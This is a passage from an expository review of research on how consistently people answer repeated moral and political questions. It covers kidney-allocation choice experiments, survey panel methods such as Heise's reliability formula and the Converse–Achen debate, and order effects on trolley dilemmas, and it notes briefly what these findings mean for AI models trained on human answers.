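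The researchers designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. In the pair that divided people most evenly, one patient would gain 10 years and the other would gain 20. The first patient had waited longer, had an elderly dependent and was underweight. The second had no elderly dependents, could work twice as many hours and was obese.

People gave their own most frequent answer 99.0 to 99.6% of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the contested pairs. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while a few split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

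Slips of the finger were not the main cause of the changed answers. Participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On the most evenly divided pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of differences to keep in mind mattered less than one might think, since the patients in one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features.

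How close the choice was for the person mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, then used those weights to score both patients in a pair. For the contested pairs, the gap between the two scores correlated with stability at 0.43, meaning that people were more likely to change their choice when the scores were close.

### What response stability hides

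If a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will still differ about 24% of the time. Always predicting their usual answer would be right 86% of the time, but predicting that they will repeat one of their earlier answers would be right only 76% of the time. So a model that had correctly learned someone's usual choices could match their new answers more often than their own old answers do.

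A person whose stability is 86% gives different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions, but the rate can be lower for a group that averages 86%. Suppose half of a group never changes its answer and the other half is stable 72% of the time. Average stability is still 86%, but people in the second half give different answers on 40% of pairs of occasions, so the average across the whole group is 20%. On the most evenly divided kidney pair, the standard deviation of stability across people was 14 percentage points, which gives an average of about 19%. That is close to the 23% that Jenke and King found when people repeated a two-way choice within a single survey. The questions were different, but the similarity suggests that a gap of days may add little to the variation already present within minutes.

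Stability scores are also higher when people see each pair fewer times. Someone who chose by coin flip every time would score about 59% on average over 20 presentations, 62% over ten and 66% over six.

On the easy pairs, the stability figure adds almost nothing to what agreement between people already shows. When 99% of all answers to a pair favour one patient, participants can rarely have contradicted themselves, so average stability must also be about 99%. A program that always chose the more popular patient would match people's answers just as well as their own repeated answers do.

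The stability score also doesn't reflect the order of a participant's answers. Someone who chose one patient in the first eight sessions and the other in the last two would score 80%, as would someone who chose differently only in the third and seventh sessions. The first person may have changed their mind permanently, while the second probably wavered.

### Comparing one session with another

Boerstler and colleagues also used the pairs that did not repeat. They fitted a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to each person's choices in each session. They then used each model to predict choices for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people.

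Even a perfectly consistent person would score below 100% on this measure, because a session's 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. To find a realistic maximum, the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule of choosing the patient who had waited longer, then, if the waits were equal, the one with more elderly dependents, and so on through the list. Models fitted to different sets of these choices agreed 88.6% of the time. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed nine points less often than that, and only six points more often than models fitted to different people.

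Both gaps need careful interpretation, because the fixed rule is unusually easy to learn and the comparison with strangers makes the difference between people look too small. Waiting time had four possible values, so it alone decides three-quarters of randomly drawn pairs under the rule, and the number of dependents decides most of the rest. Someone who weighed all five features with complete consistency would be harder to model from 60 choices and would probably score below 88.6%. For the comparison with strangers, the researchers trained each person's model on all of their sessions, up to 600 choices, which reduces chance errors in fitting. Models of strangers built from single sessions would very likely have agreed less than 73.4% of the time.

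### A larger study with harder choices

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people and more complicated patients. The patients in a pair could differ on eight features, including past violent crimes, alcohol use and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The exercise ran for up to five sessions, each showing six repeated pairs twice. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

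Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, average instability ranged from 6 to 20% depending on the pair, and it was lowest when seven features favored the same option. At 20% instability, a person's answers on two occasions differ 32% of the time. People were less stable here than in the earlier study, even though they saw each pair fewer times, which tends to make people look more stable. The extra features may explain this, but the participants also came from a different recruitment service.

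Answers were again less stable when the choice was harder. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and measured how far each repeated pair lay from the point where that person would be indifferent. Stability fell by about four points for every unit closer to that point, measured in log-odds. People who spread their weight over many features also gave less stable answers.

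This result and the earlier study's support each other, because each study avoids a weakness in the other. Boerstler's team estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs, so the same wavering answers could affect both sides of the comparison. Keswani's team avoided this by using only the other pairs. Their study has a different weakness, which is that erratic choices shrink the weights in a model of this kind and so make every pair look close for an erratic person. Boerstler's team removed that effect by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

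Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median, once by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how well the models fitted to their successive sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
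| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The narrowing in the first two groups may be due to fatigue, with people relying on one or two features to save effort, or people may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the choices alone don't distinguish these explanations.

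The evidence that the last group kept revising its priorities is weaker than it first appears. The correlation between session number and how much their weights had changed was 0.74, but the researchers measured change as a running total, which can only go up. Weights fitted to 60 erratic answers will also vary from session to session, even if the person's priorities stay the same. Agreement between sessions declined only slightly as the time between them grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If people had been steadily changing their views over the two weeks, sessions further apart should have differed much more than neighbouring ones.

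### Models trained on unstable answers

Keswani and colleagues trained several AI models to predict the choices. Two were neural networks fitted to each person separately, and one was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's answers, pooled. One of the individual networks had an error rate 0.16 higher for people whose answers and session models were both unstable than for people whose answers and session models were both stable. The other individual network showed a similar pattern. For GPT-2 the difference was 0.05, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group, probably because a pooled model learns mostly what people have in common.

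Some of this extra error is unavoidable. Suppose one group gives its usual answers 95% of the time and another 80%. A model that had learned everyone's usual answers perfectly would still be wrong 5% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. So a higher error rate for people whose answers vary more doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood their values, although inconsistent training answers also make their usual choices harder to learn.

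In the least stable group, prediction error rose with the number of choices people had made since the session used for training, which is harder to attribute to constant noise. The rise was clear when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and fell just short of statistical significance for the second. Gradual changes of view would produce this pattern, but so would boredom, if it made people's later answers more erratic. Training on the last session and testing on earlier ones could separate the two explanations. If views had drifted, error would be larger for sessions further back, whereas if people had become bored, their earliest answers should be the easiest to predict.

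### Who took part, and which cases they judged

All the kidney studies lost many participants. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 of 30 recruits in their first study and 52 of 82 in the second. Keswani and colleagues kept 404 of 1,410. People who return for session after session and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who don't, so the published figures may overstate how consistently people in general would answer. The format may instead make answers look less consistent, because few real decisions come in batches of 60, and tired people may waver more.

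With 52 people and a standard deviation of 14 points, the average stability of 86% also has a margin of error of about four points. That is precise enough to show that contested pairs are much less stable than easy ones, but not to rank the contested pairs.

The kidney choices were hypothetical, and the people making them were not doctors. A transplant doctor who had made such decisions for years, under rules that colleagues could check, might well answer more consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also allow that judgments in real life may be more stable than answers to an online survey. None of these studies tested professionals or real decisions, so they can't settle either point.

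The choice of cases probably matters most for anyone using these numbers. Philosophers and psychologists designed sacrificial dilemmas to be difficult. Boerstler and colleagues built three of their pairs to divide people, and Keswani and colleagues picked theirs from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, looking for a wide range of agreement. Neither 86% nor 99% therefore measures how stable moral choices are in general. If an AI benchmark's designers draw cases at random, many will be easy cases on which people rarely contradict themselves. They should expect human answers to be about as unsteady as those on the contested kidney pairs if they keep only the cases that people dispute.

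## Panels that follow people for years

A panel study interviews the same people several times, often years apart. Zaller and Feldman note that two interviews aren't enough to separate random error from real change, because error and change both lower the correlation between answers in the first interview and answers in the second.

A third interview helps separate lasting change from random error, because lasting change builds up over time and random error does not. Error lowers the correlation between any two interviews by the same proportion, however far apart they are, while lasting change lowers it more between the first and third interviews than between consecutive ones.

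### Separating error from change

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method based on this difference. Call the correlation between answers at the first two waves r12, and the correlation between people's true scores at those waves s12. If the question is equally reliable at every wave, then

r12 = reliability × s12
r23 = reliability × s23
r13 = reliability × s13.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so Heise added an assumption that change accumulates step by step, which makes s13 equal to s12 × s23. The equations then give

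reliability = r12 × r23 / r13
stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = s13 = r13² / (r12 × r23).

Suppose answers in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60, and answers in the first and third waves correlate at 0.55. Reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.55 = 0.65, and stability is 0.55² / (0.60 × 0.60) = 0.84. So about a third of the variance in answers at each wave is error, and people's true scores changed much less than the raw correlation of 0.55 suggests.

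Small differences between the correlations can change the results a lot. If r13 were 0.50, reliability would be 0.72 and stability only 0.69. Sampling error could easily make that much difference in a panel of a few hundred people. If r13 were 0.62, the formula would give a stability of 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation.

Heise's method also assumes that errors at different waves are unrelated. But someone who misreads a question the same way each time, or who agrees with almost any statement, repeats the same error. The method counts this repeated error as part of the true score, so it can overestimate reliability.

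If reliability differs between waves, the first formula still gives the correct figure for the second wave, but the stability estimate is wrong. Reliability could change if people become more consistent with practice, as they seemed to when they judged moral dilemmas three times. It could also change if opinion polarises, because a wider spread of true scores raises reliability. David and James Wiley proposed a version in 1970 that holds the amount of error constant and lets reliability vary. In *Two path analytic models of test-retest reliability examples from social psychology*, Valera applies both methods to data from two studies.

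Attitude questions probably violate the assumption about accumulating change more often than the other assumptions. People may really move away from their usual view for a few months and then return to it. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.8 and people's true scores correlate at 0.9 between any two of the three waves, however far apart. All three observed correlations will be 0.72. Heise's method then gives a reliability of 0.72 and perfect stability, because it treats the temporary changes of view as error.

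### Converse and the people who answered at random

The political scientist Philip Converse found a similar pattern in 1964, using a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of a typical question two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.3. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) puts the two-year correlations at about 0.3 to 0.5.

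Converse noticed that answers given four years apart were typically as highly correlated as answers given two years apart. If people had been steadily changing their minds, a two-year correlation of 0.4 should have fallen to about 0.16 after four years. The overall split of opinion had also barely moved, so if people had really changed their minds, nearly equal numbers would have had to move in each direction.

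He proposed what he called a black-and-white model, in which some people have a view and never change it, while everyone else answers as though tossing a coin. Researchers can test this model with a third wave. Suppose that 40 of 100 people are steady and 60 answer at random, with both groups evenly split between the two sides. About 30 of the random group will change sides between the first two waves. Since only people answering at random change sides, the second and third answers of those 30 should be uncorrelated. The 70 people who kept to the same side are the 40 steady people and 30 who repeated themselves by luck, so their second and third answers should correlate at 40/70, or about 0.57.

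Converse tested the model on the least stable question, which asked whether government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted correlations of 0.00 for people who had changed sides and 0.47 for those who had not. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fit other questions less closely. In one example, it predicted 0.00 and 0.47, but the actual correlations were 0.07 and 0.35. Converse thought a small number of people had really changed their minds on those questions.

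Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no meaningful belief on many issues that politicians had been fighting over for years. He later called their answers non-attitudes. By Smith's account, the share of people without a real position reached 80% in the most extreme case. Many people answered at random instead of saying they had no opinion, even though interviewers had told them that they weren't expected to have one on everything.

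The fit does not prove that the unsteady people had no view. Someone who cares a great deal about both sides and is equally drawn to each would also answer yes half the time. Converse considered this possibility and rejected it for the power and housing question, because it would mean that one group was evenly torn and another had no doubt, with almost nobody leaning 60 or 70% towards one side. He thought it more likely that the subject was too remote for many people to have formed an opinion. That is a reasonable judgment for a question about who should run power companies, but it is much less convincing for a dilemma about killing one person to save five, where people may fully understand the choice and still be torn.

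Converse also checked whether the questions were making people's answers unstable. He found that people who had brought up a subject such as race unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially more stable answers on that subject, approaching the stability of party loyalty. He believed that members of Congress would be even more stable, with about 18 in 20 taking the same side after two years. But Smith points out that Converse had no panel of American politicians, and that the questions put to candidates for Congress were often worded differently from those put to the public.

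### Achen's reply

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the questions and response categories were vague, so a person with a definite opinion could reasonably choose different answers on different days. When he estimated and corrected for the resulting error, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared.

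The correction alone can't settle the dispute, because it would produce much the same result if Converse were right. If someone answers yes or no by tossing a coin, their true score is halfway between the two and stays there as long as they keep tossing. Under the black-and-white model, all three correlations would therefore be equal, and Heise's formula would give perfect stability. The true scores would indeed be stable, but most respondents might have no opinion.

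Achen's stronger evidence concerned who made the errors. If error comes from having no opinion, uninformed people's answers should contain much more of it than informed people's, whereas vague wording should affect everyone about equally. Achen estimated the error in each person's answers and tried to predict it from the person's characteristics. The predictions were poor, and people seemed to differ only slightly in how well they understood the questions. The estimates were noisy because they rested on only three answers per question, but Achen judged that his conclusion would hold even if these characteristics predicted error much better than he had found.

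He also considered whether people were consistent only because they agreed with everything. On the two civil rights questions, someone with liberal views had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other. The same was true of the questions on foreign aid and isolationism. Yet these two pairs had the highest correlations after correction, which a habit of agreeing would not produce.

Robert Erikson's 1979 reanalysis of the panel also led him to reject a literal reading of the black-and-white model. Smith takes a middle position. He finds substantial evidence that many people give opinions they don't have. In one national survey, 26 to 31% of people offered opinions on two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and in the Cincinnati area a third took sides on a law that did not exist. But many of these answers weren't random. Someone who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act,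 which was about bank regulation, might guess from its name that it would fight inflation, and support it for that reason. That person could well give the same answer two years later, so a stable answer doesn't guarantee a view on the actual subject. Smith suspects that people fall on a continuum from having no attitude, through weak and changeable ones, to firm ones.

### Averaging many questions

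*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) revived Achen's side of the argument with a different method. Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged people's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as economic policy, and found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers. Stability was only slightly higher among people who knew a lot about politics than among those who knew little, with correlations differing by about 0.15. They concluded that most people have stable policy preferences, but that error in single questions hides them.

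Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, object that averaging reduces random variation of every kind. They write a person's answer as

answer = true attitude + u + v + pw

where u is measurement error and v is variation in the considerations that come to mind. The last term, w, is variation due to not knowing where the parties stand, and p is 1 for people who don't know and 0 for people who do. An average over many questions shrinks u, v and w alike. A rise in stability is therefore what both sides of the dispute would expect.

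Freeder and colleagues tested a narrower kind of knowledge than earlier researchers had. The phrase in their title comes from Converse and means knowing which policy positions go together on the left and on the right. They counted people as having this knowledge on an issue if they placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one at both interviews. In the American election panel of 1972 to 1976, they used four economic questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. They then repeated the analysis in five other comparisons.

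| Issues on which the person placed the parties or candidates correctly | Correlation, US 1972–76 | Average correlation, six comparisons | Average share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 27% |

Each correlation uses the average of a person's four answers, which should already have greatly reduced measurement error. General political knowledge made far less difference in the 1972 to 1976 panel, where the correlation rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. This may explain why earlier researchers concluded that informed and uninformed people were about equally stable. The six comparisons are less independent than they appear, because three of them cover different intervals in a single British panel.

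Differences in variance may explain part of this contrast. People who knew the parties' positions had more extreme average views, which by itself raises the correlation between answers over time. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured whether people stayed on the same side of the scale. People who placed the parties correctly on all four issues were about 40 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side than people who placed them correctly on none. Comparing each person's answers across issues, they found that the same person was about 12 points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it. General carelessness in surveys can't explain that difference, since it would affect a person's answers on every issue.

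Averaging answers to several questions increased stability least among people whose answers were least stable to begin with. Among people who placed no party correctly, going from one question to four barely raised the correlation. Freeder and colleagues also used a 25-question economic scale from the 1992 to 1996 panel, where they could divide people only by general knowledge. In the least knowledgeable fifth, the correlation over four years rose from 0.22 for a single question to 0.52 for all 25. In the most knowledgeable fifth, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A single answer from the most knowledgeable people was therefore almost as stable as the average of 25 answers from the least knowledgeable. Because well-informed people's answers are more stable, an AI system that predicts answers to single policy questions would probably score better on them even if it modeled everyone's views equally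 well.

On most issues, people whose answer in the first wave matched their own party's position tended to have stable views, but those who knew the party's position and disagreed with it often changed their answers. Freeder and colleagues think this may be because many people adopt their party's positions, but they leave open whether people adjust their views to fit their party or choose a party that already shares them.

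The comparison probably exaggerates how changeable the dissenters were. A Democrat who agrees with the party but mistakenly gives the opposite answer in the first wave will look like a dissenter, and will then seem to change sides by answering correctly in the second. Measurement error would therefore make people who disagreed in the first wave look less stable than people who agreed, even if both groups had equally firm opinions. This doesn't affect the main comparison between people who knew the parties' positions and people who didn't.

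Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This estimate depends on treating a correlation of 0.70 as the threshold for stability and on excluding people who disagree with their party. The share would be higher with a lower threshold, or if some of the apparent dissenters had only made a mistake. The evidence that some people's views are far less settled than others' is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. This variation between people counts against Achen's claim that vague questions explain nearly all instability in people's answers. But stability rises gradually with knowledge, so the evidence doesn't support Converse's strict division into two groups either.

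### The General Social Survey panels

Most of this dispute is about economic policy. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, covers a much wider range of subjects, including religion, sex, race, work and trust. Between 2006 and 2014 it ran three overlapping panels, interviewing the people in each panel three times at two-year intervals. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) uses these panels to estimate the reliability of 293 questions.

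| Reliability | Number of questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 62 | 21% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 71 | 24% |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 145 | 49% |
| Below 0.40 | 15 | 5% |

Answers to factual questions were generally more reliable than answers to opinion questions, especially when the facts concerned people's background or religion. Among attitudes, answers about sexual morality tend to be more reliable than answers about confidence in institutions such as banks or Congress. Most of the 15 least reliable questions were about racial stereotypes or about discrimination by race or sex.

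The election panels show similar differences. In Converse's data, party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. Opinions on school desegregation and on fair treatment of black Americans in jobs and housing were among the most stable policy opinions, those on foreign aid were less stable, and those on the power and housing question were the least stable. Freeder and colleagues found that even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing to desegregate schools. People seem to answer most consistently when a question is about their own lives, a familiar group or conduct they have long had feelings about. But the racial stereotype items show that a familiar group isn't enough. Those items ask people to rate whole groups on traits such as laziness, and many people may have no settled number in mind or may hesitate over how frank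 to be.

Some low reliability estimates in the General Social Survey reflect real events. Hout and Hastings found that unemployment and hours worked appeared less reliable than most other facts about work, probably because the recession of 2007 to 2009 cost people jobs that some later regained. Someone could correctly report being employed in 2006, out of work in 2008 and employed again in 2010. The method would still treat the middle answer partly as error, because it assumes that changes accumulate. Confidence in banks could fall and recover in the same way, so the low reliability of such questions doesn't mean that people answer them carelessly.

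### Lasting change or settled dispositions

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the same panels to compare two theories of how people's attitudes change. In the first, called active updating, people revise their views in response to new information and keep the revised view until something else changes it. In the second, people form settled dispositions early in life, and their later answers vary around those dispositions.

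The theories differ in which earlier answers best predict the third. If people update, the second answer already contains whatever the first can tell us, so the first should add nothing. If people have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally good indications of the same underlying view. Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation

answer 3 = α + φβ × answer 2 + (1 − φ)β × answer 1

to 183 questions. Here β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that falls on the more recent one. Pure updating without error gives φ = 1, and purely settled dispositions give φ = 0.5.

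Overall, the results were more consistent with settled dispositions, though they varied from question to question. Most of the change in people's answers appeared to be short-lived or due to error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

A φ close to 0.5 doesn't rule out lasting change. In the example with correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, the equation gives weights of 0.42 to the second answer and 0.30 to the first, so φ is 0.59. That looks much closer to settled dispositions than to updating. Yet for the same correlations, Heise's method gives a correlation of only 0.84 between true scores in the first and third waves, which means that some views did change. Both results can hold because, when answers contain a lot of error, an old answer still helps to measure a person's view even if the view has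 changed a little since. In this example, error accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in changes between the first and third waves, and lasting change for the rest.

The same two sociologists published a model-based version of their test in 2021, designed to detect lasting change. Philipp Lersch posed a more direct challenge in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023). Using longer-running panels from several countries, he argued that people's attitudes and values continue to adapt after their early years, for example when they go through major life transitions. Four years may be too short to catch many of these transitions. Most people in a panel won't have a first child or lose a partner in any four-year period, so even large changes in those who do will hardly affect the overall results.

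All these methods also miss changes that everyone shares, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves correlations unchanged. In Kiley and Vaisey's equation, such changes become part of α. But if every respondent became one point more accepting of same-sex couples between two waves, an AI system trained on the older answers would predict answers one point too low for everybody.

### Values and opinions on policy

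The panels don't clearly show that values are more stable than opinions on policy. One might expect them to be, since people can care about equality without knowing anything about tax law. Freeder and colleagues cite evidence from Ansolabehere's team that general political outlooks are less stable than views on specific issues. Pupils' scores on Schwartz's ten values had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 over nine months, which are no higher than those for many averages of policy answers over several years. This comparison is rough because the people and the questionnaires were different.

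People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. The teacher who wanted more government services in May and fewer in June may have cared about good schools throughout, but thought of different things about government each time. Someone who wants to reduce poverty may support guaranteed jobs in one interview and oppose them in the next because they now think cash payments work better. A stable opinion also doesn't always reflect a stable value. A loyal partisan could repeat the party's position for ten years out of attachment to the party, and would answer differently if the party changed its position.

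To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask people in every wave about their values, their beliefs about how policies work, and their views on the policies themselves. They would also need to repeat some questions within a single interview, as Jenke and King did, because with waves two years apart they can't tell a mistaken answer from a mood that lasted a month.

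## Experiments on why people contradict themselves

Long panel surveys show that most changes in people's answers are temporary, but they reveal little about the cause. Experiments can reveal more because researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the order of two questions, and see whether the answers change. They have not identified a single cause, but much of the inconsistency on hard questions seems to come from people who see merit in both answers. Careless mistakes explain little of it.

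### Seven explanations

People may contradict themselves because they have a settled view but occasionally fail to report it, for example when they misread the question, lose concentration or tick the wrong box. Such mistakes should be about as common on easy questions as on hard ones, and less common when people take more care. Achen's explanation, that vague questions leave room for different answers, also assumes a settled view.

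Converse thought that many people have no view on what they are asked and pick an answer to oblige the interviewer. If he was right, people should also give opinions on things they can't know about, and many should stop doing so when it is easy to decline to answer.

Zaller and Feldman disagree with both. In their theory, most people have reasons, called considerations, for favouring either side of most issues and never need to reconcile them. When an interviewer asks a question, people answer by averaging whichever considerations come to mind. Chance partly determines which ones do, but people are more likely to think of those they have used recently.

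More thought should make people's answers more consistent. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and, if asked twice, will give different answers 32% of the time. If they think of five and go with the majority, those figures become 94% and 11%.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have no existing preference, so they construct one when they need it. How they construct it depends on how they are asked. Choosing between two options may draw attention to different features than putting a price on each, so changing the method should move most people's answers in the same direction. People might still answer consistently if the method stayed the same.

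Economists usually describe inconsistent choices with random utility models, which Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, defend. Each option has a value to the person, and a random element raises or lowers that value a little every time they choose. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two values, in units that depend on the size of the random element. Suppose someone values one kidney patient's claim 2 units above another's. They will choose that patient 1/(1 + e^−2) = 88% of the time, and two of their choices will differ 21% of the time. If the gap is only 0.5, these figures become 62% and 47%.

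The random element may be a passing mood that alters what the person wants, or noise in working out what they want. The drift diffusion model describes the noise as an accumulation of evidence from moment to moment:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

Here α sets how strongly the difference in value affects the evidence, and ε(t) is random. The person chooses A once X rises above an upper threshold and B once it falls below a lower one. When the values are close, X drifts slowly, so the choice takes longer and depends more on chance.

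People may also vary their answers on purpose. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) describes this as hedging. In the model it uses, a person has several ways of valuing an option and goes by whichever gives the lowest value. For example, someone might judge a division of money by its equality and its total benefit. One option scores 10 for equality and 2 for benefit, and the other scores 2 and 10. Each has a lowest score of 2, but a coin toss between them has an expected score of 6 on both standards. This person does best by choosing each option half the time, and should do so even when they know they are answering the same question again.

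Finally, people may change their minds for a reason. If they do, they should keep giving the new answer and often be able to say what persuaded them.

The table shows what each explanation most naturally implies, although its supporters haven't always committed themselves on every point.

| Explanation | When the choice is close | After more thought | When wording or order changes | When people know the question repeats |
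|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | No more contradictions | Fewer | No consistent shift | Fewer |
| No view | Little difference | Little difference | Answers follow any cue | Fewer, to appear consistent |
| Sampled considerations | More | Fewer | Answers follow what the cue brings to mind | Fewer, as the same thoughts are still in mind |
| Constructed preference | More | Little difference | Most people shift the same way | Fewer, if the method is the same |
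| Close call | More | Fewer, if thought reduces noise | Shift only if the change affects the values | Fewer, if people reuse their first answer |
| Deliberate mixing | More | No fewer | No consistent shift | About as many |
| Change of mind | More | One lasting change | No consistent shift | None without a new reason |

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In March 1947 the magazine *Tide* published a poll in which Sam Gill, a market researcher, asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act. The act did not exist, but 70% of respondents picked one of four opinions on it. One of the four was that the act would be a good thing but should be left to the individual states.

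The poll is famous but weak evidence. The article did not report the size or make-up of the sample, or how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. When the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for records of the poll in 1981, they found none and concluded that it should count as an anecdote.

Controlled studies found lower figures. In one, a third of people in the Cincinnati area took sides on an invented law. Fewer people take sides when they can easily decline to give an opinion. In Schuman and Presser's experiments with two obscure but real laws, offering "no opinion" as an answer cut the share who took sides from nearly 30% to 10% or less.

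The 1987 election interviews suggest that something similar happens with well-known issues. Zaller and Feldman gave only half of their respondents an explicit way to say they had no interest in a question. Among people who knew little about politics, 38% of those with this option gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those without it. Among the most knowledgeable fifth, the figures were 16% and 3%. Respondents without the option also had to discuss the question before answering, which may have helped some of them form a view, so the gap isn't a pure measure of non-attitudes. But it is big enough to suggest that many answers about policy come from people who would rather not have given one.

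This explanation is less plausible for moral dilemmas, because people need much less information to judge whether it is wrong to push a man to his death than to judge a banking law. People who contradict themselves about the footbridge dilemma may well have a view on it, or perhaps several that conflict.

### What comes to mind

In the same interviews, Zaller and Feldman tested their theory by asking people what they were thinking. Half of the respondents answered the question and then immediately said what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in the question before answering it. Coders then classified each remark by the side it favoured. Among those who spoke after answering, between 36 and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who spoke before answering.

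Ambivalent people were less consistent. Among people who spoke after answering, those whose remarks in both months all favoured the same side gave the same answer both times in 87 to 96% of cases. Those whose remarks were evenly split did so in 50 to 59% of cases, though there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue.

However, people's remarks in a single interview hardly predicted whether they would change their answer. As with the teacher, most of the relevant conflict was between their remarks in May and their remarks in June. People may therefore feel sure of an answer that they will contradict a month later.

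People's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.70 when they made the remarks after answering, but only about 0.40 when they made them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors, which were more common for remarks made before the answer. But people who have just given an answer may also look for reasons to justify it, in which case some of the considerations they mention would be a result of the answer and not its cause.

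The theory also failed a test of its prediction that discussing a question first brings more considerations to mind and makes answers steadier. Among people who knew little about politics, the correlations between answers in May and June were 0.43 to 0.53 for those who discussed the questions first and 0.56 to 0.79 for those who didn't. Among knowledgeable people, there was no consistent difference. The comparison is unfair, because the people who didn't discuss the questions first could more easily decline to answer, which probably removed many of the least certain people from that group. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes worse predictors of their behaviour. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons think too much about what they can put into words and too little about how they feel.

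A later experiment, reported in Zaller (1990), *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared survey questions with and without arguments. The arguments changed the pattern of support on two of four issues, but there was only modest evidence that they made answers more stable. So the theory explains well why answers change, but there is little evidence for its prediction that more thought makes them more stable.

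### The order and wording of moral cases

In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. Careless slips would not produce such a large shift. The first question probably made people think about fairness.

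The order in which scenarios are presented also affects moral judgements, even among philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of moral scenarios and found effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Their larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

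Participants rated two acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or, for half of the participants, by dropping a person through a trapdoor. The switch case had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the neutral midpoint to the bad side. The pushing case changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. It seems that people who had just condemned pushing applied the same standard to the switch, but that approving of the switch made people little more willing to excuse pushing.

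The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Order mattered no less to philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Half of all participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of each case. They took about twice as long, but the order effects were no smaller.

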